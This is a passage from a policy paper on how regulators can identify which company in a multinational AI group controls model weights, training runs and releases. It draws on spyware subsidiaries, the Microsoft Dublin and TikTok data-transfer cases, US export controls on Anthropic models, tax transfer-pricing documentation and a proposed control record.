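Spyware companies offer better evidence than Manus that firms relocate to avoid regulation. *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, draws on the council's Mythical Beasts project, which mapped the global spyware market from 1992 to 2024. The project found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to get round restrictions in a single country. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, created a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers once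 export controls restricted it. The article is a policy argument and gives only this one example, but AI companies could plainly use the same tactic.

The Atlantic Council points to a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to the Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, whose parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to China's military. This was legal because US export law did not restrict the subsidiaries' access to AI services. The Atlantic Council suggests expanding the American rule that extends export restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

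Manus's move is harder to call evasion. Since January 2025, American rules have prohibited some US investments in Chinese AI companies and required investors to report others. Morgan Lewis describes a general pattern in which investors, under pressure at home, have asked companies with Chinese roots to close their Chinese offices, move their staff and stop serving Chinese customers. It does not document who asked Manus to move. Steps that help a company comply with American rules can look to Chinese officials like an attempt to take technology out of their reach. China's order may also hurt such companies in the United States, where officials could cite it as evidence that a company in Singapore is still subject to Chinese control.

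Motive is therefore an unreliable test, and a safety regulator would do better to track the people involved. The Atlantic Council recommends this because spyware founders and staff often reappear at new companies after their old ones attract attention. Company registers in Wuhan, Beijing and Singapore would show different firms in Manus's history, but Xiao Hong connects all three.

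## Stored in one country, reachable from another

Much of Meta's practical hold on Manus depended on who could log into which systems. Control of a model's weights also depends on access. One company can own the file, another can keep it on its servers, and a third can employ the people able to open it, each in a different country. Tax rules attribute little profit to legal title alone for such an asset, and title is just as weak a guide to who can run the model. Governments have already fought over files that people could reach from abroad, first emails, then the personal data of TikTok's users and, in June 2026, two AI models.

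### Microsoft's server in Dublin

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for one Microsoft customer's emails in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States. The emails were in a Dublin data centre run by an Irish subsidiary, because Microsoft stored messages near where users said they lived when they signed up. Microsoft's American employees could retrieve the emails from the United States without involving anyone in Ireland. The company refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Dublin.

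The federal appeals court in New York agreed with Microsoft in July 2016, in *Microsoft v. United States*. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the 1986 law behind the warrant did not mention data abroad. The government argued that nothing foreign was involved because Microsoft would hand over the emails in the United States. The judges held that the law's purpose was to protect users' privacy, and that the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin, where Microsoft would seize the emails. One judge, Gerard Lynch, was uneasy about the result because the customer's protection depended on a business decision by Microsoft, which relied on an unverified claim about where the customer lived.

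A 2017 case about Google exposed a bigger weakness in relying on where data is stored. To run more efficiently, Google's network automatically split some files into pieces and moved them between countries, so an email could change country between the day a judge signed a warrant and the day Google received it. Only Google's staff in the United States could retrieve such files for the authorities. Under the Microsoft ruling, perhaps no government could have obtained them. A magistrate judge in Philadelphia declined to follow that ruling and ordered Google to comply, because investigators would read the emails in the United States.

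In March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act. It requires companies that provide email or computing services to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The government then obtained a new warrant, and the Court ended the old dispute as moot.

The Act does not define control, but American courts have long used the same phrase in disputes over documents. In a 1983 tax investigation, the federal appeals court in New York made the Swiss commodity trader Marc Rich & Co. produce records from Switzerland, because "the test for the production of documents is control, not location". Courts disagree about what counts as control. In New York, the practical ability to get the documents can be enough, while the federal appeals court for the western states requires a legal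 right to demand them. In a 1999 price-fixing case, the western court refused to make an American accounting firm produce documents held by the Swiss firm of the same name, because neither firm could give the other orders.

A parent that owns a subsidiary outright will usually pass either test, since it can replace the directors. It is harder to show that a subsidiary controls its parent's files. An Irish subsidiary has no legal right to weights its parent holds in California unless a contract gives it one. Under the practical test, a court would ask whether the subsidiary gets such files in the ordinary course of business.

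The Act is of limited use for AI. It helps investigators obtain evidence of crimes but gives nobody the power to stop a model from running. It might reach a foreign developer that stores its weights with an American cloud company, because the cloud company arguably has custody of them. But if the developer encrypted the weights and kept the key, the cloud company could hand over only the encrypted data, and the Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt what they store.

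### TikTok's staff in China

TikTok, whose parent ByteDance is Chinese, stored European users' data in the United States and Singapore, and staff in China read it remotely, according to Echo Live's *TikTok given permission to challenge €530m fine over transfer of personal data*. Thousands of employees in China had access, according to PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal*.

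Ireland's DPC, which is also TikTok's lead privacy regulator in the EU, opened an inquiry into the company in September 2021 and decided it in April 2025. It treated remote access to users' data from China as a transfer of that data to China. EU law allows such a transfer only if the data keeps a level of protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. TikTok relied on standard contract terms that bind whoever receives the data, but those terms do not bind the Chinese state. The DPC found that TikTok had not properly assessed whether China's security laws, including those on terrorism and espionage, would defeat the protection. It fined TikTok €485 million for this failure and €45 million for not telling users, until December 2022, that their data went to China. It also gave TikTok six months to comply or suspend the transfers.

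TikTok had assured the DPC throughout the inquiry that it did not store Europeans' data on servers in China. In April 2025 it admitted that it had discovered in February that some of the data had been stored there. Nobody outside the company had been in a position to correct its account.

TikTok's main safeguard is Project Clover, a €12 billion programme to keep European data in a separate, protected environment, with an outside security firm monitoring access. It also replaces identifying details with codes, a process called pseudonymisation. TikTok argued that the DPC had judged a period before these measures took effect, and that Chinese authorities had never asked it for European data. In court it also said that cutting off its Chinese staff would cost billions and do permanent damage even if it later won. The companies that brought the case were Irish and British, while the staff reading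 the files were in China. TikTok called the two companies "joint controllers" of the data and said the British one would pay the fine, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok given High Court permission to challenge €530m fine* (2025).

The High Court put the ban on hold in November 2025, and the Supreme Court kept it on hold the following April. According to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, the judges considered the risk to users limited and temporary, and the possible damage to TikTok almost impossible to quantify.

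The High Court ruled on the substance on 3 June 2026. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) reports that the court upheld both findings against the company. TikTok had argued that it only had to satisfy itself that the data was safe, but the judge held that it had to be able to demonstrate this. The judge also held that the DPC did not need to study Chinese law itself, because a gap in TikTok's assessment was enough to find against the company.

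But the court also found that the DPC had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, and had rejected Project Clover as a reason for a milder order without explaining why. The judge therefore set aside the corrective orders and sent the question back to the DPC. By the end of June the DPC was reconsidering the ban, and TikTok could continue the transfers in the meantime. The status of the fine is less clear. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court left it standing, but the same judge delivered a separate judgment on the fines on 30 June, *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner* (Mulcahy, 2026).

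Two parts of this carry over well to weights. If an engineer in another country can open and copy the weights file, it makes sense to treat it as being in that country too. A developer that says its foreign staff cannot copy the weights should have to prove it, because it has the access records. To avoid repeating the regulator's mistakes, an official who orders a developer to cut off foreign staff will need to explain why the existing safeguards fall short, or a court may undo the order years later.

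### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring a licence for almost any transfer of either model to a foreigner. According to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, a report by Cyber Security News, the letter covered sending a model out of the United States or from one foreign country to another, passing it on within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The last category included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

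The government believed somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the department exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5. It withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day.

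American export law applies to items as well as people. It covers goods, software and technology inside the United States and American-made items anywhere in the world, so a sale between two foreign countries can need an American licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter's legal grounds were a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

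Both grounds are open to challenge. The second concerns particular countries, but the order also applied to Canadians and Danes. The department had advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access within export law, which suggests it thought existing law did not cover such access. An American customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

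The case for controlling the weights is stronger. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export law, since they are the technology. But the weights stay on the developer's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them alone would miss ordinary users and restrict the developer's foreign employees. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* likewise concludes that giving an employee access to the weights is probably a release of technology, while answering a customer's question probably isn't. Export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a release, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. The essay therefore finds it unconvincing to argue, as the government might, that answers are a release because a rival could train its own model on enough of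 them.

Regulators elsewhere can draw a similar distinction between using a model and holding a copy of it. For example, an Irish sales office may have unlimited use of Claude but no access to its weights.

The American order also bound a group's foreign companies, although it was not addressed to them. According to the Harvard essay, a "foreign person" includes an entity incorporated outside the United States. By that definition, Anthropic Ireland, which the group names as the provider of Claude.ai in the EU, was a foreign person and needed a licence. European customers lost access to the models because of a letter sent to San Francisco, and no European authority had a say in the decision.

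The order worked within hours, whereas the DPC's ban on TikTok's transfers had not taken effect nearly five years after the inquiry began. Some of the difference is procedural. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the Anthropic letter and that none needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The rest comes from Anthropic running both models centrally, which meant it could turn them off. If it had published the weights, the letter would have done little about copies that others already held.

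Nayyar (2026), in *‘It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma’*, reports that France's president called the controls "strictly nationalist" and warned that American suppliers could switch off their products overnight. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the order may have been a mistake but rejects the view that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. An allied government planning for an emergency does not need to settle what Washington intended, because its hospitals and banks would lose access to the model either way.

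### The records that show who controls the weights

No regulator appears to have published a test for control over model weights, so the test below is extrapolated from these cases. Its example is a hypothetical Irish company that owns a model and has 12 staff, none of whom holds an encryption key. The weights are stored on rented machines in Norway, and the parent company is in San Francisco.

| Record | What it proves | What it would show here |
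|---|---|---|
| Access permissions | Who could open, copy or change the file on a given date, and from where | 30 engineers in London and San Francisco, nobody in Ireland |
| Custody of encryption keys | Who can make the file readable, and whose refusal would keep it unreadable | The parent's security team |
| Logs of copying | Who did copy the file, who approved it and where the copies went | 14 copies in a year, none approved in Ireland |
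| Authority over the computing account | Who can start and stop the machines, add users or lock others out | The parent's administrators; the Irish company pays the bill |
| Power to delete or move the file | Who could end the model's use or take it out of the country | The parent's infrastructure team |

The Irish company would have a board, an accountant, a signed agreement giving it title to the model, and invoices from the Norwegian data centre. But if a court ordered it to delete the weights, its staff would have to email San Francisco and wait for a reply. The company's small size doesn't prove that it lacks control, because two people are enough to guard a key. In the earlier example of a $2 billion training run, an Irish company that also had 12 staff approved every request to copy the weights, so an inspector could not have told the two companies apart by counting staff.

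Each record can mislead if an official reads it alone. A list of permissions may omit a manager who cannot open the file but can add anyone, including himself, to the group that can. Logs of copying are reliable only if they are protected against editing, so the official should ask who can change or erase an entry. The computing account may be in the name of the company that pays for it, even though an administrator at the parent can lock that company out. A person with deletion rights can get rid of the model only if those rights cover all 14 copies.

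Encryption keys need the most care, because a group can split one into shares. Suppose a key has three shares and any two unlock the file of model weights. If the Irish company has one share and the parent has two, the parent can open the file without the Irish company's consent, so the Irish company has no veto. If all three shares are necessary, the Irish company can block any new use of the file, though it still cannot open it alone. A company could describe both arrangements as "shared custody". The veto also applies only to encrypted copies, so it cannot stop the use of a copy that is already running, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them.

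The easiest way to check who controls the weights is a drill with a harmless file under the same protection. The Irish company refuses a request to open the file, and the inspector watches whether anyone in the group opens it anyway. In a second drill, the parent could try to withdraw the Irish company's access. If the file is opened despite the refusal and the parent can withdraw access, the parent is in control, whatever the agreement provides.

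A parent company that has no keys to a model today can still get them by replacing the subsidiary's directors with people who will hand them over. American courts would probably find that the parent has control on that basis, and a regulator deciding who must answer for the model could reasonably do the same. In an emergency, the regulator also needs to know how long the parent would take to get the keys, and who could run or copy the model in the meantime.

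### Whether the records would help a thief

Developers have a good objection to handing over this material. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of everyone who can copy a frontier model, with their employers and cities, to choose whom to bribe, deceive or threaten, and could use copying logs to find the backups. Governments have lost sensitive personnel records before. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check files on about 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. If one authority collected access lists from every developer, a single breach could expose them all.

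The objection applies much more strongly to keeping copies of the records than to looking at them. Inspectors could read the logs at the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. For most purposes they need only job titles, employers and countries, so the names could stay with the developer until an investigation required them. Inspectors need to know who holds the keys, but they never need the keys themselves.

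Inspectors who take nothing away have to trust that the company will not rewrite the logs later. A cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, largely solves this problem. If the developer sends the regulator the hash of its access log every month, an inspector who reads the log a year later can tell whether anyone has altered it, because changing a single entry would produce a different code. The hash reveals nothing useful to a thief, but it cannot show that the log was complete in the first place. TikTok's mistake about its Chinese servers is a reason to have an outside firm check the systems that produce the logs.

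American export law may also hinder the AI Office in using its power to test a model's weights, because the office's inspectors count as foreign persons. The June letter, while in force, would on its face have required a Commerce Department licence for them to examine the weights of Mythos 5. A European regulator that expects to need such access in a crisis would have to agree on it with the US government beforehand, because the developer cannot lawfully grant it alone.

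## What tax reporting and dispute settlement offer an AI regulator

Tax authorities also need information that companies keep in other countries, but they don't have to negotiate for it case by case. Since 2016, large groups have prepared standard annual documents about themselves, and the authorities send some of these to each other. The authorities also have procedures for when two countries claim the same profit. An AI regulator could copy some of these practices, and could sometimes use the tax documents too.

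### Three documents

Under the OECD's rules, the parent writes a master file describing the whole group, with a chart of its companies. The parent must state which companies own the important intangibles, where the main research centres are and where the group manages its research. Each subsidiary writes a local file about its dealings with the rest of the group, the sums involved and how it set the prices. It also names the people to whom local managers report and the countries where those people have their main offices.

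In its country-by-country report, a multinational group gives its revenue, profit, tax, capital, accumulated earnings, employees and tangible assets for each country. It also lists its companies in each country and their main activities, such as research or holding intellectual property. A group must file the report once its worldwide revenue exceeds €750 million (Doeleman, Langenmayr and Schindler, 2024, *Could Country-by-Country Reporting Increase Profit Shifting?*). Only about one multinational in six is that large, but the reports cover roughly 90% of multinationals' profits.

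The master and local files go to the tax authority in each country where the group operates, often only on request. The parent normally files the country-by-country report with its home tax authority, which forwards it to the others. The United States sends these reports only to countries with which it has a specific agreement.

Suppose the invented group with the $2 billion training run reports $4 billion of profit and 12 employees in Ireland. Any inspector would notice a profit of $333 million per employee. But the inspector could not tell from these figures that a committee in San Francisco decides on each run, or that the Irish staff actually guard the weights. As Doeleman and colleagues note, the American tax agency uses the reports to decide where to look and has committed not to adjust anyone's tax based on a report alone.

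### What changed after reporting began

The studies reviewed by Doeleman and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether the reports reduced tax avoidance. Joshi compared groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it. The affected groups paid a slightly higher share of their profits in tax, but Joshi found no robust sign that they moved less profit abroad. De Simone and Olbert found that groups closed subsidiaries in tax havens and spent more on equipment and staff in European countries with favourable tax rules. Nessa and colleagues used American tax records and found no evidence that US groups shifted less profit, perhaps because the tax agency already had much of the information from another form.

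Doeleman and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose the tax rate is 30% in Germany, 19% in Poland and zero in the Cayman Islands. Moving €1 million of profit to the Caymans saves €300,000 if it comes from Germany and €190,000 if it comes from Poland. Once inspectors can see the Cayman total, the group wants to keep it down, so it first stops moving profit from Poland, where the saving is smaller, and may even move more from Germany. This fits data from about 50,000 subsidiaries, in which profitability rose in groups' low-tax subsidiaries and fell in their high-tax ones after reporting began.

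Joshi, Markle and Robinson (2026), in *Private Country-by-Country Reporting and the Misalignment between Profits and Economic Activity*, found that groups brought profits and activity closer together, but that subsidiaries with a lot of activity and little profit did so by cutting fixed assets. An AI developer could react similarly. If a British regulator complained that researchers in London had no say over releases, the developer could move them to California instead of giving them a say.

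Comparisons around the threshold provide evidence mainly about groups with revenue near €750 million and little about one the size of Alphabet. Economists also cannot observe profit shifting directly, as *Profit Shifting of Multinational Corporations Worldwide* (2022) points out, so they infer it from profits that look too high for the activity in a country. The reports they use group small countries together and may count some profits twice. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that multinationals shifted about $1 trillion to tax havens in 2022, or 35% of the profit they made outside their home countries. Six years of reporting had clearly not ended the practice, but nobody knows what the total would have been without the reporting.

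The European Union now goes further by requiring large groups to publish a version of the report. The prospect of publicity seems to have had some effect. Soffe and Incerti (2026) found in *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming* that companies under closer media scrutiny raised their effective tax rates by 5 to 8 percentage points before they had to publish anything.

Romania applied the new tax reporting law first, and its experience is a warning for AI regulators. Aliprandi, Cretu and Valuta (2026), in *Comply, Refuse, or Defer*, estimate that 569 groups from outside the EU had to publish reports there and that only 20% did. Of the 164 reports they collected, 63 were incomplete, and Apple's covered only its Romanian business. In 35 cases the subsidiary explained that its parent had not supplied figures for the group. This can be legal, because the law cannot compel a parent outside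 the EU and allows a subsidiary to publish what it has and explain the gap. Romania had no specific penalty for failing to publish, so weak enforcement may explain part of the low publication rate.

An AI law that relies on an Irish subsidiary to report on its Californian parent would have the same weakness. The law could address this by treating an unexplained gap in the report as the group's failure and basing the fine on the group's turnover, or by barring new models from sale until the missing information arrives.

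### When two countries disagree

Suppose Britain adds £50 million to the taxable profit of a subsidiary that does research for an American parent. If the United States doesn't reduce the parent's taxable profit, the group pays tax twice on the same £50 million. Most tax treaties let the group ask for a mutual agreement procedure, in which officials from the two tax authorities negotiate. They might settle on £30 million, so that Britain drops £20 million of its increase and the United States reduces the parent's taxable profit by £30 million. The group supplies information but doesn't take part in the negotiations. Unless the treaty provides for arbitration, the officials don't have to reach agreement.

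Transfer pricing disputes that authorities closed in 2024 took an average of 30.9 months, against a target of 24, according to the OECD's *Tax certainty* (2025). Three-quarters of all disputes ended in full agreement and only 4% in no agreement. BDO's *Transfer Pricing News* counts 1,265 new transfer pricing cases in 2024, whereas Pinner (2025), in *OECD Reports Sharp Uptick In Transfer Pricing Dispute Cases*, reports more than 2,500. The higher figure probably includes each case twice, once for each authority. Authorities resolved disputes faster in 2025 and closed a record number, according to a headline in Orbitax's *OECD Tax News*.

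A group can also settle its prices beforehand through an advance pricing agreement, which fixes the method for several years. These agreements took even longer to conclude, averaging 39.6 months in 2024. EY (2026) reports that the American programme averaged 44.1 months in 2025 and concluded 110 agreements, down from 142.

In a joint audit, officials from two or more countries examine a group as one team. Since 2024, EU law has required a tax authority to answer another member state's request for a joint audit within 60 days. The law also lets visiting officials take part in interviews. The OECD's yearly figures on disputes don't cover joint audits, so it is harder to say how long these audits take.

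Court cases such as Apple's and Cameco's can last more than a decade, but even the negotiated procedures are far too slow for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developers release a major model roughly every 110 days. At that rate, they would release eight more during an average transfer pricing dispute and about eleven while a group waited for an advance agreement.

Some countries suspend tax collection while tax authorities negotiate a dispute, which is fair to a company that may not owe the money. Suspending an order to stop a dangerous AI training run would defeat its purpose, so AI regulators would need a provisional answer about who must obey it. They could require every company that might control the run to comply at once, and settle later which authority should supervise it.

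AI developers also have less incentive than taxpayers to report problems between authorities. A group asks for the mutual agreement procedure because it is paying tax twice, but a developer loses nothing by keeping quiet if the British and Irish regulators each assume that the other is watching a training run. The regulators therefore have to look for such gaps themselves. Joint interviews are a good way to do this, because a manager cannot tell the British that Dublin decides and the Irish that London does when both are present.

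Advance agreements also list "critical assumptions", such as how the business is organised, and may end if one of these changes. A safety regulator and a developer could similarly agree on who takes each decision, on the assumption that, for example, most members of the release panel work for the London company. If one member's move to California ended that majority, the developer would have to report it and the agreement would lapse. Such an agreement should take much less than three years to reach, since there is no price to negotiate.

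### A control record for a frontier developer

No AI law appears to require a document listing who can refuse what, and for which company. The draft below adapts the tax documents for that purpose. It uses the same invented group, with invented names and dates.

| Decision | Person and employer | Country | Power to refuse | Latest use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a training run | Helen Marsh, chair of the budget committee; parent | United States | Yes, by committee vote | Ended a run after six weeks, March 2026 |
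| Pause a run immediately | Duty engineer, by rota; London company | Britain | For one day only | Paused a run to repair a hardware fault, May 2026 |
| Release a model | Peter Lindqvist, chair of the release panel; London company | Britain | Yes, by majority; the parent's chief executive can overrule | Delayed a model by seven weeks, January 2026 |
| Copy the weights | Aoife Daly, head of security; Irish company | Ireland | Yes; the parent can withdraw her access | Rejected a request from London, April 2026 |

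The last column is the hardest to fake, because a real refusal leaves evidence, such as an annoyed email from the person refused. It also shows a weakness in this group. The duty engineer has paused a run because of a broken machine but never for a safety reason, and after a day the decision returns to California. An official reading the record would want to ask what the engineer would do if a model started attacking another company's computers on a Saturday night.

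The developer should update the record within days when someone changes employer, country or powers, and keep the old versions. Directors of both the parent and the subsidiary should sign it, so that the parent cannot later disown it. For security, the names could stay with the developer, as with its access lists. The regulator would hold everything else, along with a 24-hour phone number for someone with the power to stop a run.

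Existing rules require parts of this. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must define who manages the most serious risks and who checks that work. The Code describes responsibilities by level of the organisation, such as the board and senior managers, but does not require signatories to say which company employs these people or where. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they review safety before deployment and how they protect unreleased weights, but the framework does not have to name anyone.

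Gomez and colleagues propose internal audit, in which a team inside the company tests its controls and reports to the board. They distinguish audits of models from audits of governance, which examine who may decide, who can override a decision and how staff raise concerns. They consider governance audits cheaper and less disruptive, and expect the results to stay valid longer because governance structures seldom change. That assumption looks optimistic, since Google reassigned control of Gemini's development in a single reshuffle in August 2026. Still, an internal auditor would be well placed to test the control record by checking who approved several past releases.

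A group could try to avoid filing a record by spreading a run over several subsidiaries. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) addresses a similar loophole by treating companies that formally collaborate on a model as one developer. It also recommends that developers produce an itemised, auditable account of the money and computing power behind each model. If the account showed which company had paid for each item, it would be a useful check on the record. A company recorded as having commissioned a run would need to explain why it had paid for none of it.

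### Comparing the record with the tax file

A group's tax file often describes who controls its research. The Irish company in the example can keep the profit from the models only if it controls the risk that research fails, so the group's tax advisers have a strong incentive to write that Irish directors choose the projects and can cancel them. If the control record instead names a committee in San Francisco, at least one of the two documents is wrong or out of date.

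The contradiction can also run the other way. A group might tell the EU's AI Office that its Irish directors oversee safety, while the local file describes the same company as a reseller that makes no important decisions and so deserves only a small margin. In DeepMind's case, the contract research payments suggest that the tax file attributes control over the research to the company's customers in the Alphabet group. If so, the file would support other evidence that the London company does not make the important decisions on training.

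A mismatch does not prove lying, because both documents may be true if they describe different decisions. Control over a commercial risk, for example, is different from the power to refuse a release. The comparison works best for decisions that both documents cover, especially whether to fund a research project and whether to continue it. The tax file also describes a past year, and advisers write it to defend a price. An official who finds a contradiction should therefore use it to decide which minutes and emails to request.

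Because of tax secrecy, an AI regulator can't simply ask the tax office for a company's file. The OECD's model treaty, on which most tax treaties draw, requires an authority to keep information from abroad secret and use it for tax. It allows another use only if the laws of both countries permit it and the authority that sent the information agrees. Country-by-country reports have even tighter limits, and the OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026), a review of 142 jurisdictions, checks whether authorities keep the reports confidential and use them properly. National laws add their own penalties, and in the United States an official who wilfully discloses a tax return without authority commits a felony.

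Secrecy binds the officials, but the company is free to hand over its own papers, and the AI Office can ask a provider for them directly. Article 91 of the AI Act gives the Office the power to demand documents, with fines for incomplete or misleading answers (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The power has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission prefers to begin with informal talks (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*), and a request for the tax file could start there.

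An Irish provider could not easily answer that its parent has the file, because Irish law requires companies in groups above certain sizes to have a master file and a local file ready and to give them to the tax authority within 30 days of a request. Article 91 covers extra information only where the AI Office needs it to assess compliance, so the provider may object that tax papers have nothing to do with AI safety. The office would have a stronger case if it asked only for the pages on research management, model ownership and reporting lines, and let the company black out the prices.

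If the company refuses, a legislature could authorise the tax authority to share those pages, or require developers to file them with the safety regulator. The company could also consent in writing to the tax authority releasing them. The safety regulator should promise not to pass what it learns back to the tax authority. Otherwise an engineer who admits that staff in California make the decisions might expose the group to a large tax bill, and the company's lawyers would keep engineers from admitting it.

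### Documents written to suit the group

The obvious objection to relying on tax files is that groups try to write whatever helps them. HMRC found groups whose descriptions of their business had been wrong from the start, and Apple's tables of responsibilities listed work that its Irish companies did not do. Once developers know that a safety regulator may read the tax file, their advisers will also make it agree with what they tell that regulator.

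Penalties can be better at getting a document written on time than at making it true. In the United States, a group whose transfer prices are badly wrong can owe a penalty of 20% or 40% of the unpaid tax. To avoid the penalty, it must have had reasonable documentation when it filed its tax return and must produce it within 30 days of a request. This stops a group from composing its explanation after the audit begins, but it also encourages long, defensive files. A control record with a fixed form and one line per decision leaves less room for defensive writing.

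An early document is useful even if it is false, because it commits the group to an account before anything goes wrong. If the group has stated in its records that Lindqvist can refuse a release, and the regulator learns after an accident that nobody asked him, it has a clear false statement to punish. But the penalty has to be large enough to matter. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company that spends $2 billion on one training run.

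Interviews are the best test of whether the record is true. An inspector can ask Lindqvist about the January delay, then ask the manager whose launch he held up, and compare their answers with the messages they sent at the time. Coaching one witness on an organisation chart is much easier than getting several people to invent the same argument, with the same dates, about a model they all remember. The regulator should choose whom to interview and hold the first interviews before the company has seen all the questions.

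When the evidence is thin, the burden of proof decides the outcome. In American transfer pricing cases, the company has to show that the tax agency's figure is arbitrary, capricious or unreasonable. That burden is heavy, but Facebook used its own forecasts to cut billions of dollars from the agency's valuation. A safety law could borrow competition law's presumption about wholly owned subsidiaries and assume that the parent controls every training run, release and copy of the weights, unless a subsidiary could show that it had successfully refused something the parent wanted.
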